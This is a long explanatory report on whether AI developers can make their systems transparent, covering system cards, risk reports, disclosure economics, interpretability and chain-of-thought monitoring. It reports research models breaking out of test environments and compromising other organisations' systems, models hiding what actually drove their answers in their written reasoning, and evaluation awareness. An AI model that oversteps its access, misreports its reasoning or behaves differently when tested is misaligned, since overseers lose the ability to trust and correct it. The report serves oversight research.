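# Can AI developers make their own systems transparent, and what would independent access require?

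## What is hidden in an AI system, and from whom

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that produces text, images, computer code or actions based on patterns in large amounts of data. A few companies build the most capable models. These developers also hold most of the information about them, including what went into a model, how it behaved in tests and what went wrong during development. People who call for transparency want outsiders to have enough of that information to judge the developers' claims for themselves.

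Suppose a developer claims that its model does not help with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon. Whether anyone outside the company can check this depends on what the developer learned while making the model and how much of that it has shared.

### How developers make a model, and who learns what

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the work into six stages, which overlap in practice.

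To assemble training data, developers and the workers they hire gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of what they consider harmful. The developer knows which sources it used and what its filters removed, but the public usually learns little of this. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes their training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic (software-generated) data. Readers cannot tell from that description how much of the mix dealt with, for example, dangerous pathogens.

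Pre-training comes next. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of a network affects the next and so determine how the model responds to any input. The developer runs the data through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No programmer chooses the individual numbers. The developer ends up with the weights, copies saved earlier in the training, and records of how much computing power it used. It keeps all of these private unless it chooses an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the finished weights.

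The resulting base model is good at predicting what comes next in a text, but it is not necessarily a useful or careful assistant. Developers therefore adjust the weights further in post-training, using worked examples and rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks approve. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. The developer knows which examples it used and what it rewarded, and it may keep a "helpful-only" version of the model that never went through safety training.

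Customers rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. At this fourth stage, system integration, developers add filters that block some inputs and outputs, and a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's question. The developer can examine the model and the filters separately, while outsiders generally see only the combined result.

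Developers alternate between adjusting a model and testing it until the results satisfy them, then test it again before release. This produces scores, transcripts, failed runs and internal arguments about what the scores mean, and developers select some of this material for the system card. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered the incidents, reproduced them or confirmed the account.

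After a system is released, information about it arises in more places. Users see its answers. A business that builds a product on another company's model has its own logs and settings, but not the model's weights or training data. The developer collects user feedback, tracks how the system performs and changes it in response. Some models are never released publicly. Leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything they sell, according to Bengio and colleagues, and outsiders know least about those systems.

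### Secrecy and technical opacity

Suppose a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen. If the system prompt forbids the topic, the developer knows this and could tell anyone who asked, so outsiders don't know the reason because the developer has kept it secret. If the prompt doesn't mention the topic and the refusal comes from the weights, the developer could publish every weight and still be unable to say exactly why the model refused.

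Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) is the usual source for this distinction. She separated deliberate concealment by companies and states from the opacity that comes from the scale and workings of machine-learning algorithms. She also named a third obstacle, that most people cannot read code.

Technical opacity originates in pre-training. A model may contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and it represents information across many of them, so researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Interpretability methods aim to explain a model's inner workings, but Bengio and colleagues caution that these methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly. Even if researchers solved this scientific problem, developers would still know things about their data and tests that nobody else did. An open-weight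 release makes a model's weights public but does not explain them.

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protecting intellectual property, staying ahead of competitors and keeping their models secure. But secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. Developers could end much of the secrecy immediately by publishing the information they withhold. Technical opacity can only be reduced through research, which secrecy slows down because independent researchers cannot study what companies withhold. These researchers also cannot afford to build their own copy, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

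### The public, regulators and auditors

Different groups of outsiders have very different needs. The public, which includes customers, journalists, voters and most academic researchers, has only what the developer publishes and its own experience of the product. Any information released to the public also becomes available to would-be attackers.

Even with their legal powers, government regulators may not see much more of an AI system than other outsiders do unless a law requires access or the company cooperates. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, treats an outside regulator as the typical investigator who can observe only a system's inputs, outputs and external behaviour, and a developer examining itself as the typical investigator with full access.

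Auditors, many of whom prefer to be called "evaluators", are outsiders who check a developer's claims or test its models, often under contract and a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a compromise that their position makes possible. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's.

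Under such an arrangement, the public trusts the auditor instead of the company, and usually sees less than the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how audits should work, recommends full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Developers already redact their risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the scope of redaction among the company's changes to its safety policy since the previous report.

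### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and access

Disclosure is information that a developer releases about its model or itself, to any of these audiences. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and anyone with access can run one, including the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard.

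Testing the claim about dangerous tasks by putting a thousand questions about pathogens to the model is an evaluation. Publishing the score is disclosure. An auditor would check whether the questions were hard enough, whether the company tested the same version it sells, and what happened to the runs that came out badly.

It also matters who does the checking. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than "audit" when a product team examines its own work. He also points out that an audit does not by itself hold anyone to account, because it only produces information that others must then understand and use.

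How much an auditor can find out depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, for example the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
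- White-box access opens up the whole model, so that an auditor can inspect the weights and the internal activity they produce, and can train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, internal documents, logs, staff and the results of the developer's own tests.

Usage of terms such as "grey-box" varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, for example, applies it to a business that holds the logs and settings of a model it deploys but cannot see inside the model. Setting resources aside, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe stronger access as bringing an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. They regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without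 knowing what access the auditor had.

### What a reader would need to know to believe one claim

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted individuals and organisations can get Mythos, which has looser ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two, dated September 1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The claim "This model does not help with dangerous tasks" is therefore false of the underlying model, and true of Fable only as far as its safeguards hold.

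To believe the claim about any model, a reader would have to know at least the following.

1. Which version does the claim describe, and on what date? Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new pair in November, again one model with two sets of safeguards. Even within a version, things move. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A test from June describes a stricter product.

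2. Which model actually answered? According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), queries to Fable 5 on some topics received a response from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who put biology questions to Fable 5 could have been measuring Opus.

3. What counts as "help", and what counts as "dangerous"? Helping a novice make a known weapon and helping an expert design a new one are different thresholds, and a model can pass one while failing the other.

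4. What did the model learn from? Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the information that developers could give evaluators. On training data, the list includes the share of material with both harmless and harmful uses, and an estimate of how much of it got past the filters.

5. How did the developer test it? A reader would want to know the number of questions, how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the safeguards were on. A refusal may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that an instruction in the system prompt holds it back. Charnock and colleagues note that seeing the prompt can help an evaluator tell which. There is also evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may make its behaviour in the test a poor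 guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

6. How often do the safeguards fail, and has anyone found a way past them? Exact answers would be as useful to an attacker as to an auditor.

7. Who else has looked? The name of an outside tester means little without the access and time that the tester had, and some assurance that the developer could not soften or withhold bad findings.

A developer could publish answers to several of these questions, but readers would have only its word that the answers were accurate and complete. It has good reason not to publish full details of its safeguards, and it may not know whether its model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Can AI developers make their own systems transparent, and what would outsiders need to see, and on what terms, to check those systems independently?

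## What developers publish about themselves, and how far it can be believed

Most of what outsiders know about the leading models comes from what their developers publish, mainly system cards and risk reports.

### System cards and risk reports

The system card grew out of the "model card", a short fact sheet on a model's uses and limits that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. System cards can now run past 200 pages. The developer's staff write them, mostly from tests the company designed and ran, and sometimes include a section on what outside testers found. The cards contain scores, sample outputs, descriptions of safeguards and a judgement on whether the model needs stronger ones, but seldom enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose.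 It found that companies test their flagship models extensively but often reveal little about their methods, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release.

A system card describes one model at the time of its release. In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing broader risk reports, and it plans a new one every three to six months. The first covered the company's activities as a whole, including its security, its monitoring and the models it runs only internally. It dealt with four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research that advances too fast for society to cope, help with known chemical and biological weapons, and help with new ones. For each, Anthropic explained how the harm could occur, what its models could do and what protections it had, then rated the risk. The ratings ran from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"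 for new weapons. Anthropic concluded that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

So one company gathered the evidence, made the argument and graded it. Outsiders can only partly see who did this work and who approved it. The trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was fairly open about this. It listed its four authors and two colleagues who had reviewed it, and was published alongside an outside review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The title pages of the two 2026 reports carry only the company's name.

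Anthropic's October 2024 rules, as quoted in the commentary *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, had staff write up the case that a new model fell short of a danger threshold and send it for approval to two insiders, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust had not used this power when the August report came out. METR did review one section of the February report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

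Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), staff gave the model access to internal documents, message channels and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment (a model's tendency to act in ways its developer would reject) misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It described the section as largely faithful, but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for entirely omitting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

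Without this review, readers could not have known that the missing incident was important. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its question and decided whether to publish the answer. Nobody outside the company can say what a person with the same access would have found.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much companies disclose. They score developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on, against 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The 2025 edition has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 on the model itself and its tests, and 36 on its use and effects after release.

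Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

A point means that a company has disclosed something specific enough to meet the definition, not that the disclosure is true or that the practice it describes is a good one. Wan and colleagues also gave points to companies that lacked a piece of information but named the party that had it, and generally to companies that explained clearly that a contract stopped them from answering. Even an accurate answer can tell readers little. One indicator covers how a company gets its training data and includes a list of methods. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* names web crawling, the company's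 own products, licensing, human annotation and synthetic data, which is little more specific than the description in Anthropic's system card.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

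The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM, the highest in the Index's history, to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

The average scores for 2024 and 2025 do not measure the same thing, although they seem to support the title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the 2025 results. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. For 2025 the researchers kept only 9 unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made several of them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in almost any terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company could therefore have lost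 points in 2025 even if it published exactly the same information as the year before.

The group of companies also changed. Four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. In 2024, companies wrote their own reports and often used them to publish information for the first time, so part of the rise in the average from 37 to 58 came from asking companies for that information.

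Some evidence still points to a real decline, regardless of how the indicators were worded. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. These drops seem too large to blame on stricter questions, since IBM and Writer improved under the same ones. Several important companies therefore seem to have become less open, but the overall averages do not show by how much.

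The 2025 edition is the latest on the Index's website. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the same study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. There are therefore no comparable scores for 2026, when companies made some of their most striking disclosures.

### When silence gives a company away

Economists have a well-known argument for why companies might reveal everything voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose every firm knows the quality of its product, on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally common. A firm can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot forge the proof. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

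If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 0.5. Any firm above 0.5 would then do better to show its proof. Once those firms have, the silent ones average 0.25, and buyers who understand this pay them no more than that. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by disclosing too, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 0.125, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, a developer that kept quiet about its safety tests would in effect be admitting that they had gone badly, and nobody would need to make disclosure compulsory.

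The argument holds only if buyers can check the proof, know that the firm has it, and assume the worst when the firm doesn't disclose it. Disclosure must also do the firm little harm, but developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold some information.

Ronald Dye's paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that buyers know the firm has evidence. Some firms have none and cannot prove it, so a firm with bad evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

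Say that a share q of firms hold evidence about their quality, and the rest hold none. Firms with evidence of quality below some cutoff t stay silent. The silent group is then a mixture of firms that are hiding something, whose average quality is t/2, and firms with nothing to show, whose average quality is 1/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by speaking and by staying silent, so t has to equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

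t = [q·t·(t/2) + (1−q)·(1/2)] / [q·t + (1−q)]

Multiplying out gives

q·t² + 2(1−q)·t − (1−q) = 0

and solving this for different values of q gives the following results.

| Share of firms with evidence (q) | Cutoff (t) | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

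In this model, when half of the firms have evidence, those in the bottom 41% can hide it. When nine in ten have evidence, the bottom 24% can still hide it, which is a large share given that only one firm in ten really has none. Buyers judge the silent firms correctly on average but cannot tell them apart, so they treat a careful firm that has no evidence as worse than it is.

An outsider who could find out whether a firm holds evidence would change this, even without the power to publish that evidence. Suppose q is 0.5 and an auditor exposes half of the firms that withhold evidence. Buyers value an exposed firm at t/2, the average for firms that withhold evidence, so silence becomes riskier and the cutoff falls from 0.41 to 0.30. The cutoff falls to 0.09 if the auditor exposes nine in ten, and to zero if the auditor exposes them all, in which case the original unravelling argument holds again.

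Real audiences may be less suspicious than the ones in these models. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second participant guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more if the guess was high. With full unravelling, everyone with a number above 1 would show it. In the experiment, people showed high numbers and hid low ones, and guessers who saw nothing guessed too high on the whole, as the people hiding numbers had expected. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been.

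Readers of system cards rarely get that kind of feedback, because they rarely find out what a company left out. If they treat a missing result as neutral, a developer gains by withholding below-average results, even when everyone knows it ran the tests.

The Index results seem to fit Dye's model better than unravelling. Ten of the companies approached in 2025 did not take part and were not scored. Their reasons included that the company was not an AI developer, that such transparency did not suit a firm with business customers, and that the team was too busy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a very high one. If silence harmed these companies much, they would have been competing for the highest scores.

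The three companies at the top, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, so the excuse about business customers is weak. One possible explanation for their scores is that corporate buyers can question a supplier before signing a contract and go elsewhere if it doesn't answer. Members of the public have much less leverage over a chatbot's developer. With so few companies in the sample, this is only a guess.

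### Failures that Anthropic reported itself

In 2026 several developers published damaging facts about themselves that outsiders had not known. These disclosures are a better test of the theory than a good score in a system card, because a company has little reason to invent a failure.

Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that from May 2025, when it first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of suspicious traffic, which might otherwise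 have alerted someone.

To check whether the gap had caused harm, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

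That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on an AI model's reading of a huge body of text and staff members' reading of 92 transcripts, and the public has only the company's account of both.

The gap was already open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time filters among the company's protections. Anthropic now says that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it has raised its rating for February to "low". Readers could not have spotted the error from the report, and by Anthropic's account the company could not have spotted it either, because it did not know about the gap. This is the situation Dye described, in which a company's silence may mean only that it has no evidence. Anthropic concludes from the episode that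 there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The second case began on July 30, when Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR's investigation of the incidents, and discovered a fourth incident among them, dating from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic first pass to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

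Anthropic changed its explanation along with its count. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In the later assessment it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had been hurrying to disclose. The July statement was prompt and, as far as anyone can tell, sincere, but it was wrong on two important points, so even readers who completely trusted Anthropic's honesty would have been misled.

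In both stages, an outside event prompted Anthropic to look for incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed nothing until events at OpenAI led it to look back through its records. The fourth incident came to light because the auditor, METR, was about to receive the files, though it had not yet read any of them. In Dye's model an auditor exposes firms that hide evidence, but here the prospect of an audit helped the company find evidence it did not know it had.

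Similarly, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few people on the contractor platforms were using models beyond their assigned work. The Next Web reported that the company had been unaware of the problem for several weeks, then contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

It can be hard to say what a company knows. Casar, a member of the US Congress who has been questioning Anthropic about the incidents, cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication by models in late May, but that nobody passed on how significant it was. In one sense, OpenAI had held the evidence since May. In his follow-up letter to Anthropic, Casar repeats a question that he says the company had not addressed, whether anyone there or at Irregular, an AI security firm, had seen unusual activity before July 23. To judge Anthropic's disclosure, outsiders need to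 know whether the company was unaware or slow, and they depend on the company to tell them.

Holz's point in *Science*, that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified these events, therefore holds for nearly all of them. The exception is a further incident Anthropic mentions, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The institute is also outside the laboratories, but it could report the incident because it was running the test.

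Anthropic had little choice but to disclose the fourth incident, because METR was going to get the transcripts. It could probably have stayed silent about the filter gap, which no outsider appears to have been close to finding. Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly to get other developers to check for the same gaps. It may also hope to earn trust that will make its other statements more believable, and some readers have responded that way. thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, thought moderately better of the company after the August one because it had revealed a good deal it did not have to.

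He made that opinion conditional on Anthropic not having left out the worst. That condition matters because an admission can be believable but incomplete. A company with ten failures might report the six that are least embarrassing or most likely to leak, and its report would sound just as candid. The redacted incident shows that the August report left out at least one serious matter.

Some of the report's conclusions would be hard to check even with full disclosure. Logs could confirm or refute the figure of 133 million exchanges, but the misalignment rating is harder to check because, as thezvi notes, nobody has strictly defined the boundaries between the levels. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August while arguing that its evidence probably still supported "very low", and thezvi would lean towards "medium". The unravelling argument doesn't cover this kind of rating,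 because it is about claims that an outsider can prove true or false.

Candour also puts a developer at a disadvantage when its rivals do not match it. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. By the unravelling argument, readers should now suspect those rivals of similar gaps or worse. In practice the headlines were about Anthropic, and a competitor that has never searched its records has nothing to report, so voluntary disclosure can reward a company for not looking. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers of the most capable models to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. This requirement would serve Anthropic's own interests, since it already makes such disclosures, but it would also reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

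### What employees may tell outsiders

A company's staff are the people most likely to know when management has withheld evidence. If they could speak freely, withholding it would be riskier, as it is when an auditor may expose the firm. Employment contracts usually prevent staff from speaking freely. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to share the company's information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, sometimes even after they leave.

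In the best-known case, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former employees from the promise. Until then, outsiders could infer very little from the silence of former employees, who might have had no concerns or might have kept quiet because they had a great deal of money at stake.

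A few weeks later, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements left them able to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They said ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover concerns about risk and to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that companies have real trade secrets to protect.

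Developers have since put more effort into internal channels. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that protects staff from retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety rules and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. The Transparency Index has an indicator for whether a company discloses a whistleblower protection policy. Such policies can help a company find out about problems that might otherwise go no further than the team that noticed them, as happened at OpenAI in May. The public benefits only if the company then publishes what it has learned.

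A company can also lift its employees' duty of confidentiality when they speak to a particular outside party. Anthropic's agreement with METR about the cybersecurity incidents allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The investigators can then check the official account against what the people involved remember, which readers of a risk report cannot do. However, the permission comes from the company, and the agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

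## How well developers understand their own models

Anthropic had to correct its first account of the cybersecurity incidents partly because it had relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. The company had the transcripts and the weights but still misjudged why the model had acted as it did. Developers can disclose only what they know, and researchers have two main ways to find out more. They can examine the activity inside the network while it runs, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

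### Tracing an answer through the network

A unit in a neural network usually stands for more than one thing, which makes the network harder to interpret. Anthropic researchers described one unit that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way round this problem. They train a second network to imitate parts of the first. It has far more units than the parts it copies, and the training penalises it for using many of them at once, so each unit tends to settle on one recognisable subject. Researchers call these units features, and label them by looking at the passages that activate them. They then run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External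 Discrepancy* (2026), which builds on the method, gives the formula for the contribution of a source s to a target t:

A = a × w

Here a is how active the source is and w is how strongly it influences the target. The result is an attribution graph, a map of arrows leading from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". But the graph describes the imitation, so the researchers had to test it on the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the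 swap should not have worked so well.

The same paper gives early evidence that a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Such an account explains only part of what the model does. When the researchers ran the imitation in place of the parts it copies, its top prediction for the next word matched the original's about half the time. To make a graph fit a particular prompt, they add the remaining difference as "error" terms that nobody has interpreted. They also take as given which earlier words the model attends to, although that is often the interesting part. The team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts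 it tried, and that the cases it published were successes. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of expert work.

Those figures date from 2025 and from models much weaker than today's. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has since presented a way to automate the labelling of features, which makes graphs faster to read but does not shrink the error terms.

Optimists think the method will improve quickly enough to matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But a month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had found that a much simpler classifier did better than features from a closely related technique at a practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. The team cut back its work on the technique. Defenders of features reply that a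 classifier finds only what its makers thought to look for, while a feature can reveal something nobody expected. That seems right, but it makes features more useful for suggesting possible problems with a model than for showing that it has none.

Evidence for an account of a model's internals can also be weaker than it looks. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, as it looked for security flaws in code. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether its reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes did this well, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model had just read.

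The researchers then interfered with the activity that the vulnerability probe had picked out, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. That is some evidence that the activity mattered, but interfering with randomly chosen directions also changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. In a second study, an authority's hint changed the models' answers to factual questions, and seven different analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism responsible for the change. Such a mechanism may still exist, as Li and colleagues point out, or the computation may be spread too widely to describe briefly.

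### Reading the model's written reasoning

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass through its network. To solve harder problems, it writes down intermediate results and uses them as input (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). These written steps, called the model's chain of thought, are in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read them and look for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several rival developers, called the chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

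Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

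Critics dispute what such percentages mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on small open-weight models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves something out, which does not by itself make it false. A model's reasoning may also mention a hint that made no difference, so *Lie to Me* (2026) used three other models to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and did not count mentions of a hint that the reasoning then dismissed.

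Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised a more important objection in 2025. They argued that the models in the hint experiments could have answered without any written reasoning, so the text could have been a justification after the fact. When a task is too hard to do without writing things down, a monitor should be able to see the relevant steps. This is the optimists' best argument, since the most dangerous plans would presumably require a lot of written reasoning.

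Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested it on four open-weight models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's details. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model would have given the answer less than 1% of the time without it. They then removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the same diagnosis. If p₁ is the rate with the detail and p₀ the rate without it, then at least this share of the answers must owe something to the detail:

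R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

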